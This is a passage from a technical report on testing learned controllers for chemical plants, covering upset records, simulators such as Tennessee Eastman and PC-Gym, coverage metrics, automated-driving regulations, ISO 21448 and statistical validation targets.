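Even a plant's own records undercount upsets, because operators correct many of them before they become serious enough to report. Suppose the cooling-water pressure drops five times a year. Four times, an operator notices and cuts the feed within a minute, and no one writes a report. The fifth time, the tank overheats, an alarm sounds and someone writes a report. An engineer who counts reports will estimate the exposure at one drop a year, but a learned controller that replaces the operator's routine corrections will have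 to handle all five.

Human drivers prevent crashes in the same way, but a car that records continuously also captures the cut-ins that ended harmlessly. Most plants also record continuously, in a database of measurements called a historian, so engineers could adapt the tagging method. One tag might mark each fall of more than 20% in cooling-water pressure within five minutes, and another each time an operator lowered the feed by hand. A search for the first tag followed closely by the second would find most of the four missing cases.

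Some prevented upsets leave almost no trace. An operator who hears a pump rattling and switches to the spare may leave only a maintenance request. Data historians often discard small or brief changes to save space, which can remove the first minutes of a disturbance. Operators can move the feed valve by hand for many reasons besides falling water pressure, so someone has to check a sample of the matches.

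When the search finds an upset that an operator prevented, the engineer still has to simulate what would have happened if the operator hadn't acted, because a replay shows only what happened.

### Plants that do resemble one another

The strongest reply to this is that many plants are alike. Air separation units all distil air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Chillers and many boilers come from manufacturers' standard ranges, and pumping stations have a limited number of parts. For these, a category such as "power dips for half a second" or "demand falls by a third within a minute" means much the same thing at every site.

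If one company owns the sites, most of the confidentiality problem also disappears. An industrial gas company with 40 air separation units, each with one power dip a year, would collect 100 examples in two and a half years. The example reactor would need 500 years to record 100 cooling losses. The company would also know which units had been modified, which the people running an outside database might never find out.

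The 40 units aren't fully independent, however. If ten of them are on the same regional grid, one storm can produce ten records of the same event. The units also differ in ways that matter for control, such as how much liquid oxygen they store and how suddenly their customers change demand. The pooled data are most useful for estimating how often outside events occur, but each site still needs its own starting states and simulator.

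It would therefore make sense to start with utilities that one owner operates at many sites. The reactor's owner could pool records from its cooling-water station with those from other stations, even if nobody else has a comparable reactor. The resulting exposures would cover the loss or warming of the water, which is the first row of many reactor scenarios.

### Tennessee Eastman and PC-Gym

Process-control researchers already share simulated plants, which are a kind of scenario. The best known is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel, of the chemical company Eastman, published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles unreacted gas, and a column that purifies the product. A controller receives 41 measurements and can adjust 12 inputs. Downs and Vogel based it on a real process but changed the chemicals, reaction rates and operating conditions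 to protect the company's secrets. Disguising a whole plant this way could address the confidentiality problem, although the simulation no longer represents any real site exactly.

The simulator came with 20 numbered disturbances, including warmer cooling water, the loss of a feed, slowly drifting reaction rates and a sticking valve. Downs and Vogel left five of the 20 unexplained. Many later studies add a 21st, a feed valve stuck in its normal position. The shared numbering lets different research groups compare controllers on the same fault.

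The list contains no exposure data. Warmer cooling water might occur every summer and the loss of a feed once in ten years, but an average score over the 21 disturbances counts them equally. The disturbances form 210 possible pairs, but the usual data sets have only one disturbance per run. The simulation stops when the process crosses a shutdown limit, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa, so it doesn't show whether a release or an explosion would follow. It also doesn't include an operator, who might improve or worsen the outcome.

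*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) is a more flexible, open-source tool for training and comparing learned process controllers on simulated equipment, including a stirred reactor, an extraction column, a crystalliser and a set of four water tanks. The user gives its disturbance generator the lowest and highest value of each disturbance and a list of that disturbance's values over time.

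In one experiment, the researchers trained two controllers on the stirred reactor, one with a method called SAC and the other with DDPG. Partway through each run, the feed temperature changed from about 77 °C to a random value between 57 and 97 °C. The SAC controller reacted strongly, while the DDPG controller was more cautious. The researchers compared both with an ideal controller that had a perfect model and was given the disturbance in advance. Over ten disturbances from the training range, SAC fell short of the ideal by 77 points on average and DDPG by 139.

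The order reversed when the feed went to 102 °C, only 5 °C beyond the range. SAC overreacted and caused a large temperature spike, and its gap grew to 525, against 408 for DDPG. One disturbance on a small simulated reactor isn't a general reason to prefer DDPG, but it shows how much can depend on where the range ends, which a database of real upsets is supposed to determine.

The random draw also treats every temperature in the range as equally likely. Suppose a controller fails whenever the feed is more than 15 °C from normal. With PC-Gym's even distribution, it fails in 25% of runs. If real feed temperatures followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C, it would fail in about 0.3%, and a tester who took 25% as the failure rate in service would overestimate it by a factor of about 90. Bloor and colleagues chose the even distribution to demonstrate the generator, and it is a reasonable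 choice for training.

| | Exposure | Combinations | Human action | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | None | Possible, but rare in the usual data sets | None | Simulation stops at the shutdown limits |
| PC-Gym | User chooses the values | User can write them | None | Software can record broken limits but not the harm |
| Incident databases | Very rough | Often described | Often described | Main content |

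### Incident reports as a source of scenario types

The process industries also have collections of accident reports, such as the European Union's eMARS database of major accidents. These are the nearest equivalent to crash databases, and they contain what the simulators leave out. A typical report might describe how a failed pump, a misleading instrument and a late decision combined to cause an accident.

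The reports rarely give enough numbers to reproduce the event. An entry might state that cooling failed and a reaction ran away, without giving the remaining coolant flow, the amount of unreacted feed or the time when someone noticed. Such an entry is a functional scenario, and the engineer has to supply the parameter ranges for the plant being tested. A few full investigations give enough detail to reconstruct the event in a simulator, but they mostly cover the worst accidents.

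Frequencies are also hard to extract. Ten reports of cooling failure could come from a hundred reactors or from ten thousand, and the database usually doesn't record how many reactors the reports cover. Near misses often fall below the reporting threshold, so the reports understate how often upsets occur and overstate the share that end badly.

A report of one accident can add a scenario that a plant's own data would never have suggested, however much of it there was. In December 1997, an air separation unit exploded in Bintulu, Malaysia. Investigators concluded that combustible particles from forest-fire smoke had probably entered with the air and built up inside the equipment. Other owners of such units could then add smoky air to their lists of scenarios, but they would still have had to work out how much smoke their own unit could safely take in, and over how many days.

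## Coverage metrics and what they can show

Even if the learned controller passes every test in the simulator, the reactor's engineers still need to know how much of its domain those tests exercised. Coverage measures this relative to a defined set of conditions or scenarios, so the same tests can have very different scores depending on the set.

The partial loss of coolant described earlier has eight parameters, from the tank's starting temperature to the operator's response. With five levels for each, such as 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C for the cooling water, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. An engineer might run only 35 of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurs in at least one run. With the exposures from the earlier sections and an invented list of 12 upset types, those 35 runs would score as follows:

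| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | Levels of each factor that occur in some run | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Scenario types | Upset types with at least one run | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Pairs | Combinations of two values | 700 of 700 (100%) |
| Triples | Combinations of three values | At most 1,960 of 7,000 (28%) |
| Full combinations | Combinations of all eight values | 35 of 390,625 (0.009%) |
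| Exposure | Share of a year's upsets that belong to a tested type | 0.2 of 4.2 (5%) |

A safety case that claims "100% coverage" without naming the measure could therefore rest on 35 simulations of a single upset.

### Values, types and combinations

The first row shows the simplest measure, which in driving is usually the share of ODD attributes tested, such as rain, darkness and tunnels. A score of 100% means that every listed value was tested at least once. Five runs would be enough for the reactor, because each run can use a new level of all eight factors. But those runs might test a fouled jacket only with cold water and warm water only with a clean jacket, and so never test conditions close to those in which cooling is insufficient.

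100% coverage of scenario types means that every type on a list has been tested at least once. The score depends heavily on how finely the list divides the possibilities. If an engineer splits "loss of cooling" into a failed pump, a stuck valve and a blocked pipe, the score falls even though the tests are the same. DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, recommends describing scenarios in words, broadly enough to help cover the whole scenario space. Such broad descriptions make a finite list possible, but each entry then includes many different cases, and one test gives little evidence about the others.

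A list can also be incomplete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) separates coverage of the ODD from coverage of the driving data from which the scenarios came. The second kind of coverage would be useful in a plant. If the historian contains 500 disturbances and the 12 types describe only 430 of them, the list leaves out the other 70, even if the tests have covered all 12 types.

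Combinations are where the numbers grow. Suppose each run simulates 48 hours, which leaves time for a cold spell before the failure and a long recovery after it, and the simulator is a thousand times faster than real time. All the combinations then take

390,625 × 48 hours ÷ 1,000 = 18,750 hours

or 781 days on one processor. A thousand processors would finish in 19 hours, so this isn't hopeless for a simple reactor model. But it covers only one type of upset, and four more factors would multiply the work by 625.

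Testing pairs takes much less time. Eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 700 combinations. One run covers 28 of these, one for each pair, so at least 25 runs are needed. With this many factors, some combinations have to repeat, so the real minimum is a little higher. This is why the example has 35 runs, which take under two hours.

The argument for testing pairs is that many failures depend on only one or two factors, but a learned controller may well have a weakness that depends on three. For example, it might fail to cut the feed when the catalyst is at 70% activity, the cooling water is at 30 °C and the cooling fades over ten minutes, because together these resemble an ordinary warm afternoon. The 35 runs include every pair of these conditions but at most 28% of all possible triples. Thirty-five combinations chosen at random would have about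 a 25% chance of including this one, so the pairwise design is hardly better than random selection for three-way causes.

The faulty triple occurs in one combination out of 125, so random testing has a (124/125)ⁿ chance of missing it in n runs. After 373 runs, or about 18 hours of computing, there is a 95% chance of having found it. An engineer who suspects three-way causes can therefore look for them with a tiny fraction of the runs in the full set. Even the full set would show only that the controller passes in this simulator, at the chosen levels of the chosen factors. The controller might still fail at 27 °C, or because of an impurity that isn't among the eight factors.

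The denominator should also exclude combinations outside the reactor's domain, which, as noted earlier, requires at least 600 kW of cooling with the tank at 85 °C. If the jacket levels are evenly spaced from 75% to 100%, six of the 25 pairings of jacket condition and water temperature don't meet this requirement. Removing every combination that includes one of these pairings leaves 296,875 inside the domain. The excluded combinations are still worth running to check whether the plant detects that it has left its domain, but they should be scored separately.

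### The gaps between tests

Because most of the eight factors are continuous, the five levels are partly arbitrary. An alternative is to measure how well the tests spread through the space. One such measure, called dispersion, is the size of the largest gap:

dispersion = the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test

If the engineers scale each factor to run from 0 to 1 and place the five levels in the middle of five equal bands, every possible point has a test within 0.1 of it in every factor. No set of fewer than 390,625 runs can guarantee this. Halving that distance to 0.05 requires ten levels per factor and 100 million runs, which would take about 548 years on the same processor.

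Engineers can't test every point in a continuous space, so they choose an acceptable gap and define full coverage as having a test within that distance of every point. This would be strong evidence if the results changed slowly between tests. Suppose the gap is 0.1 in each factor and the hottest test peaked at 100 °C. If changing every factor by up to 0.1 never changed the peak by more than 5 °C, no point in the space could exceed 105 °C. But close to a runaway, a small change in cooling can decide whether the tank settles or keeps heating, and a learned controller may respond inconsistently to nearly identical inputs.

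Even spacing also wastes tests on cases where the result is obvious. Under the EU's 2022 driving rules, published on EUR-Lex, an automated car travelling 20 km/h faster than a vehicle that cuts in must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 0.71 seconds. At a difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. These figures are for vehicles in which everyone is seated and belted. If a tester runs 100 cut-ins at the 20 km/h difference, with times to collision spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, only about two fall within 0.1 seconds of the threshold. Adaptive sampling, which a later section covers, puts more tests near such thresholds.

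### Weighting by exposure

Exposure-weighted coverage gives common conditions more weight than rare ones. This makes the score more relevant to everyday operation, but it can hide a lack of tests for the rare events that stress tests are meant to examine. A score of 100% means that the tests include every kind of condition in the plant's records, at whatever level of detail the engineers used to sort them.

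Coverage depends heavily on whether it is measured by operating time or by number of upsets. The example reactor loses cooling 0.2 times a year. If each loss lasts an hour, that is 0.2 hours out of 8,760, so a set of tests that leaves out cooling failures can still cover 99.998% of operating time. If coverage is counted by upsets, as in the table, the same tests would miss about 5% of them. For coverage to reflect danger, the engineers would also have to weight each upset by the harm it could do.

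Weights from records also cannot account for events that have not happened yet. For critical scenarios, the 2022 EU rules on EUR-Lex address this by recommending that parameters cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only those already in databases. For the reactor, 20 years of water temperatures up to 29 °C would not justify leaving out 32 °C.

### States the controller creates

All of these measures count test inputs. In a dynamic process, the plant's states also depend on how the controller responds, so the inputs alone don't show which states the plant reaches. Two versions of the learned controller could be tested on the same 390,625 combinations and get identical coverage scores, although one keeps the tank close to 85 °C and the other often runs it at 103 °C. Retraining can turn the first version into the second while input coverage stays at 100%.

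Engineers can measure state coverage by dividing the plant's states into cells. Ten temperature bands from 60 to 110 °C and ten bands of unreacted feed from 0 to 50% give 100 cells, and the score is the share of them that the simulated runs visit. A reactor that stays at 85 °C with fresh catalyst hardly leaves one cell. If an upset chills the tank and then warms it, the run visits several cells, including the dangerous ones where the tank is warm and still holds a lot of unreacted feed.

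State coverage is harder to interpret than input coverage. Some combinations, such as 105 °C with 45% unreacted feed, are probably out of reach, because much of the feed would react while the tank warmed. The score should count only states the plant can reach, but finding those states is often as hard as proving the controller safe. A low score may mean either that the tests were too easy or that the controller is good at keeping the plant away from unsafe states.

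Engineers can help separate these explanations by starting some simulations directly in the difficult cells. If the controller never brings the plant to 75 °C with 18% unreacted feed, they can start a run there, as in the handover tests of the fallback. They then know both where the controller takes the plant and how it handles states it normally avoids.

Researchers have developed more exact measures for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. The reactor is one, since its temperature changes continuously while its trip is either active or not. One of their measures uses star discrepancy, a mathematical test of how evenly points fill a space. It considers every box that starts at the lowest corner of the space and calculates

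coverage = 1 − the largest difference between a box's share of the visited states and its share of the space

Suppose every visited state lies between 60 and 85 °C and has less than 10% unreacted feed. That box covers half the temperature range and a fifth of the feed range, so it contains 10% of the space but all of the visited states. The difference between those two fractions is 0.9, so coverage is at most 10%. A test generator can use the score to choose which part of the space to target next. The score is less useful for judging the controller, because a reactor isn't meant to spend equal time in all of its possible states.

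The switches are easier to count. The reactor can be under the learned controller, under the fallback or tripped. Five changes between these states are possible: each controller can hand over to the other, a trip can interrupt either, and the fallback can take over after a trip. The learned controller can't take over directly after a trip because its domain excludes start-up. A score of 100% means only that each change occurred at least once, and a handover at a steady 85 °C counts as much as one from a cold tank. It is still a useful minimum, since a test set that never hands control to the fallback has an obvious gap.

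The order of the states can also matter. Cells that include the amount of unreacted feed capture most of a cold spell's lasting effect on the tank, but a controller that uses past measurements may still respond differently depending on how the tank reached its present state. Engineers can count the sequences of cells that occur in the runs, although the number of possible sequences soon becomes very large.

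Another kind of trajectory coverage measures how far one run can represent its neighbours. If the engineers can show that runs starting close together stay close together, a single simulation is enough to determine the result for every starting state around it. This works well when the controller is holding the tank steady, because small differences shrink, but badly after a total loss of cooling, when they grow. If heat release doubles with every 10 °C and the reactant doesn't run out, a 1 °C difference between two tanks doubles in under seven minutes at 85 °C and in 100 seconds at 105 °C. The tester therefore needs the most runs for the states where the reactor is most dangerous.

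### What driving rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving, which SAE described at the session as parallel regulations. They are Regulation No. 185 (R185), for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 UN agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency NHTSA, each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to begin bringing all or part of a global technical regulation into its own law, but may give written notice that it can't.

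R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the contracting parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the delay at roughly one month.

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, calls R185 the first regulation to require manufacturers to prove coverage of the ODD for certification in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The paragraphs it quotes support part of this claim. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), the safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads are sufficient, and the evidence must include conditions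 at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

R185 is "first" only in a narrow sense. The EU's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex) already require manufacturers to generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD, and to document how they did so. R185 and its global counterpart seem to add a coverage metric and a target, which the EU provisions on traffic scenarios don't require. Foretellix cites one requirement as paragraph 5.3.2.13, which appears to be the global regulation's numbering, since WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) matches paragraph 5.3.1.3 of that regulation to paragraph 7.3.1.3 of R185.

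The word "prove" is also too strong, because the quoted text requires "reasonable" coverage and leaves the metric and the target to the manufacturer. A developer could in principle choose a measure on which 35 runs score 100%, and the assessor would have to object that the measure is unsuitable. This fits the drafts' general approach. According to the session reports with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Foretellix's summary that miles driven are not evidence also goes further than the text it quotes, because assessors combine results from three sources, including real-world testing.

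The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a drafting proposal from April, lists four bases for judging coverage: the operating environment, the system's behavioural competencies, scenario types, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none is enough alone. For the reactor, the equivalents might be the conditions in its domain, the responses the controller must be able to make, the list of upsets, and the plant's operating limits.

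An annex that Foretellix quotes allows testers to measure coverage by the competencies and performance a system demonstrates during testing, as well as by the scenarios used. This is the closest the driving rules come to measuring state coverage. If the reactor's controller never has to cut the feed in any of its tests, an engineer who measures competencies will notice, regardless of the input coverage score. But a test can show that the controller cuts the feed without showing that it does so when the tank is full of unreacted material.

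Some of these coverage provisions may change. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper of 30 September 2026 on mismatches between R185's requirements and its section 8, which describes the assessment. The paper raises the possibility of aligning, simplifying or even removing section 8. That section contains several of the coverage provisions that Foretellix quotes, but not the requirement for metrics and targets.

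The EU took a different approach in its amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which lifts the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking and adds a list of tests in seven groups, such as collision avoidance and failures. The manufacturer selects the tests relevant to its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios from within the ODD. In one test, testers place a small object in up to eight positions on the car's path, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp.

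The amendment contains no coverage metric, so full coverage means completing a checklist. This is easier to defend in a car park, where the vehicle travels at no more than 30 km/h and can nearly always stop, than on a motorway. A standard checklist for reactors would be cheap and easy to audit, but each event on it would need a starting state, such as a fouled jacket.

ISO 34505:2025 deals with turning scenarios into test cases. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the standard's scope, which includes criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and methods for choosing tests by priority. The scope also includes coverage of functional and technical requirements, which none of the measures in the table capture. An engineer could list what the reactor's controller must do, such as limiting the time spent above 95 °C, and check that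 each item has at least one test. A score of 100% would show that every written requirement had been tested, but a requirement with one easy test would count the same as one with a hundred hard tests.

### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan's plant-safety guidelines on AI reliability, issued by the council of three ministries mentioned earlier, are closer to the reactor's situation than any driving rule. The second edition, from March 2021, adapts a general guideline on machine learning quality by AIST, a national research institute. AIST has since revised that general guideline.

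The guidelines decide how much evidence an AI component needs by assigning it levels on two scales, one for risk avoidance and one for performance. The risk-avoidance level depends on how serious the harm from a wrong output could be and whether people could still prevent it. Higher levels set stricter requirements for the data, the trained model and the testing. On the example reactor, a learned component that only suggests setpoints to an operator would probably need a lower risk-avoidance level than one that moves the feed valve. The driving rules don't make this distinction because they apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task.

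Under the guidelines, developers assess coverage in two steps. They first decide which combinations of conditions matter enough to distinguish, such as warm water with a fouled jacket. They then check that the data set contains enough examples of each combination, with no gaps within it. The first step is close to the combination coverage described above. The driving measures often omit the second, which is needed because a hundred examples of warm water with a fouled jacket may all come from the same week in August.

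This works well for some of the guidelines' five use cases, such as predicting pipe wall thickness, because the prediction doesn't change the pipe. It works less well for optimising operation, because if an optimiser recommends a hotter reactor and the operators follow its advice, the plant's data changes. The original data set might cover 83 to 88 °C thoroughly, but after a few months the reactor might spend most of its time at 92 °C.

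The plant's owner can check for this with the same cells used for state coverage. If 98% of operating hours in the first month fell in cells with plenty of training data, but only 70% did in the sixth, the optimiser has moved the plant away from the conditions that its developers tested. The developers would then need to collect new data or restrict the optimiser's recommendations, even if the reactor has had no upsets.

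## Unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448

A coverage score depends on a written list of scenarios. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that would lead to harm but that the developers haven't identified, so it isn't on the list, and even a score of 100% doesn't show that it is missing. Under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), developers of driving systems should still look for such scenarios and estimate the risk from those they haven't found.

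### How harm occurs when nothing is broken

ISO (2022) describes a causal chain that starts with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the system's specification or a limit on its performance. The insufficiency has no effect until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. The system then behaves hazardously, but harm follows only if the surroundings make that behaviour dangerous and nobody regains control in time.

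ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. People may be hurt if a lorry is close behind, but not if the road behind is empty.

The station that pumps cooling water to the example reactor could have the same kind of problem. Suppose the station supplies five units and a learned controller sets the pump speed. Each running unit warms its share of the water by 12 °C. In the training data, all five units ran together or stopped together, so cool return water always meant low demand. The controller learned to save electricity by slowing the pumps when the return water is cool.

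One spring, the owner stops the other four units for maintenance but leaves water flowing through them. The reactor stays at full production. Its warm water mixes with cold water from the idle units, so the combined return is only 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 °C warmer than the supply, and the controller slows the pumps. If this leaves the reactor with 250 kW of cooling, half of what it needs, the tank reaches its trip temperature in about 17 minutes, as in the earlier calculation for a partial loss of coolant.

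| Step | Emergency braking | Cooling-water station |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The system can mistake a road sign for a vehicle | The controller treats cool return water as low demand |
| Triggering condition | This sign looks like a vehicle to the sensor | Four units are idle while the reactor runs |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes hard on a clear road | The pumps slow down when the reactor needs full flow |
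| Conditions for harm | A vehicle close behind cannot stop in time | Neither the operators nor the trip stops the feed in time |

Every pump and thermometer worked, and the software did exactly what its training had produced.

ISO 21448 also takes into account insufficiencies that are dangerous only in combination. If the reactor's controller cut the feed as soon as cooling ran short, the station's mistake would only reduce production. The tank reaches the trip point only if the reactor's controller has a weakness too. A team that tests the two controllers separately could pass both and miss the dangerous combination.

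### Why fault analysis is not enough

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for cars. According to ISO, it assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the system deviate from that function. For plants, the general standard is IEC 61508, which covers emergency shutdown systems, for example (*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, 2022). IEC 61511 derives from IEC 61508 (*AI at work*, 2021).

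ISO considered treating functional insufficiencies like the station's as design faults under these standards. It chose a separate framework because, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports, such insufficiencies need different countermeasures. A spare pump protects the reactor against a broken pump, but a spare copy of the controller would receive the same cool return water and slow the pumps just as the original did.

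The distinction also affects estimates of how often the station endangers the reactor. Suppose broken equipment at the station causes a dangerous loss of flow 0.1 times a year, and the owner idles the other four units twice a year. The station then endangers the reactor about 2.1 times a year. An estimate based only on equipment failure data would be too low by a factor of about 20, and better pumps would hardly reduce the actual rate. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026) similarly argues that protecting the AI in a plant is not the same as protecting the process.

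A process plant cannot claim compliance with ISO 21448 because the standard covers only series-production road vehicles. It also excludes hazards such as chemical reactivity and the release of energy, unless the system's intended function directly causes them. A learned controller that overheated a reactor would fit that exception, so the standard's reasoning still applies to process control.

Published applications to process controllers are hard to find. All 51 papers that Patel and colleagues reviewed concern automated driving, but their search terms required this, so they could not have found a plant example. There may be no plant examples, or companies may have done such work without publishing it.

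### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the cooling-water station, the four areas might contain these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: all five units run at a steady load | Area 2: a unit restarts faster than the pumps can speed up |
| Unknown | Area 4: snow covers the pump house and makes no difference | Area 3: four units are idle while the reactor runs |

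ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that the 2022 standard replaced, describes how scenarios should move between the areas. When an engineer discovers the idle-unit scenario, it moves from unknown hazardous to known hazardous. The team can then give the controller the status of each unit, or require operators to run the pumps by hand during partial shutdowns. Once tests confirm that the change works, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous.

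A known hazardous scenario may remain if its risk is low enough. In one of ISO's 2019 examples, the developers of an emergency braking system removed every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can, which they accepted because a can rarely rolls in front of a car. But a low average risk across a fleet isn't sufficient if a particular structure makes the car brake every time. The same reasoning applies to a company with 40 stations, one of which idles four units every spring. The average risk may be small, but the people at that station face the danger every year.

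Nobody can directly measure the size of the unknown hazardous area, although diagrams of the four areas usually show it shrinking during development. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. The standard instead lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

### Exploratory tests and validation targets

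The 2019 specification lists 12 such methods, including long road tests, fleet tests, randomised inputs, worst-case analysis and comparison with existing systems. For unknown scenarios, ISO most emphasises testing enough under sufficiently random conditions. ISO also asks for a reason to believe that the mix of test conditions represents real use, or the particular use under test.

Random tests of the station can find the idle-unit problem only if the simulator can produce it. If the simulator has a single load setting for all five units, no number of runs will find it. If each unit can run or stop independently, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 95 random runs have a 95% chance of including the dangerous one. Software can also direct the search toward failures, which the next section covers.

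Developers also need to set an acceptance criterion, which states the tolerable risk, for example one accident in a given distance. To support the claim that they have met it, they set a validation target, such as a certain number of test hours without hazardous behaviour.

An annex to the 2019 specification shows how to derive a target for false emergency braking. The developers start with how often ordinary drivers have rear-end collisions. They then simulate false braking with realistic gaps between cars and realistic reaction times for the driver behind, which gives the share of false brakings that end in a collision. With invented figures, if drivers have one such collision every 2 million kilometres and 5% of false brakings cause one, the target is

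2,000,000 km × 0.05 = 100,000 km per false braking

A trip likewise makes the target for a plant controller less demanding, because it stops most of the controller's dangerous actions from causing harm. Process engineers may even have an advantage over automotive engineers, since they routinely divide a plant's overall risk target among its layers of protection. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to break such a target down into requirements for components.

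### How much uneventful operation is enough

Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs a period long enough that a system with that rate would get through it without an event only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

The 2019 specification gives the general formula τ = −ln(1 − α) ÷ λ, where τ is the amount of testing, α the confidence and λ the rate of events. A test that lasts only as long as the average interval between events, 1 ÷ λ, gives 63% confidence.

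Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance without a death would have to be

2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even then, the result would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

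Commercial fleets have made such distances possible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, it has probably passed 275 million by now.

This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, however. Waymo has changed its software many times, and its cities and roads differ from the national average. Its record also includes deaths, one of them in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. The national figure counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. One death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

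The figures for plants are much harder to reach:

| Rate to rule out | Uneventful operation needed | Time with 50 identical plants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 1 plant-year | 1 week |
| 0.1 a year | 30 plant-years | 7 months |
| 0.001 a year | 3,000 plant-years | 60 years |
| 0.0001 a year | 30,000 plant-years | 600 years |

By this measure, the 35 uneventful days of Yokogawa's first field test rule out only rates above about 31 hazardous events a year. For a reactor with a dependable trip, it might be enough to show that the rate is below 0.1 a year, but even that would take 30 uneventful years at one plant.

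At a target of 0.1 events a year, one event during the test raises the required total from 30 to about 47 plant-years. If it happens in year five, the plant needs about 42 more years. ISO similarly warns that continuing after an early incident may require more testing than starting again from zero. The owner can justify restarting the 30-year count only by showing that the repair removed the cause and added no new problem.

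A thousand processors, each simulating a plant at a thousand times real speed, would simulate 30,000 plant-years in 11 days, but those years would contain only the kinds of events that the simulator's developers included.

### The chance that the next upset is of a new type

The Good–Turing estimate can use a plant's records to give some evidence about what is missing from them. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague.

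Suppose ten cooling-water stations have recorded 400 upsets in ten years. Engineers sort them into types and find 12 types that have occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next upset is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all upsets = 12 ÷ 400 = 3%

This works because any one of the 400 upsets can be treated as if it were the most recent. It would then have been new only if none of the other 399 was of the same type. That is true of 12 of the 400, so the next upset should have roughly a 3% chance of being a new type.

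Each station has four upsets a year, so a new type should appear at each one about once every eight years. Because 12 is a small count, the true chance that an upset is of a new type could easily be from 1.5% to 5%. The estimate also includes harmless new types. If one in ten new types could lead the controller into hazardous behaviour, a new hazardous type would appear at a station about once in 80 years.

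The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide upsets into types. If they defined types by every pressure and flow to three decimal places, each upset would be unique and the formula would give 100%. With only two types, "water" and "electricity", it would give zero. A useful division puts two upsets in the same type only if the controller should handle them the same way.

A more serious gap in the old records is that they omit conditions that were harmless under the previous controls. The pumps ran at a fixed speed then, so idling four units did no harm and nobody recorded it as an upset, though the station may have done it 20 times. The learned controller made a normal day hazardous, and an estimate from past upsets cannot show how many other normal days it could affect. Engineers can partly fill this gap by running the new controller on simulations of ordinary days, including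 rare arrangements such as a partial shutdown.

### Ageing and plant changes

Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the period on record. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes cites ageing facilities as part of the background to its AI guidelines, so this assumption is doubtful in the plants that might adopt AI.

Suppose a controller causes 0.02 hazardous events a year in a new plant and 0.3 a year after a decade of fouling and wear. The owner runs it in ten new plants for three years, or 30 plant-years. The expected number of events is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.6), or 55%. If the owner sees none, it would probably conclude that the rate is below 0.1 a year. That is correct for those three years, but the rate in the same plants will later rise to 0.3.

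Retraining causes a similar problem. If developers retrain the controller every year, no version accumulates more than one year of operation in a single plant. That year can rule out only rates above three a year. The developers can carry over evidence from earlier versions if they can show that the new one behaves the same way in all relevant conditions, but this is hard to show for a learned rule.

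The Good–Turing estimate depends on the next upset coming from the same mix as the previous 400. A new feed supplier, pump or operating target can change that mix suddenly, but the formula would still give 3%, even the day after a complete rebuild. An owner could recalculate the estimate from recent records only, but the result would be less certain because those records contain fewer upsets.

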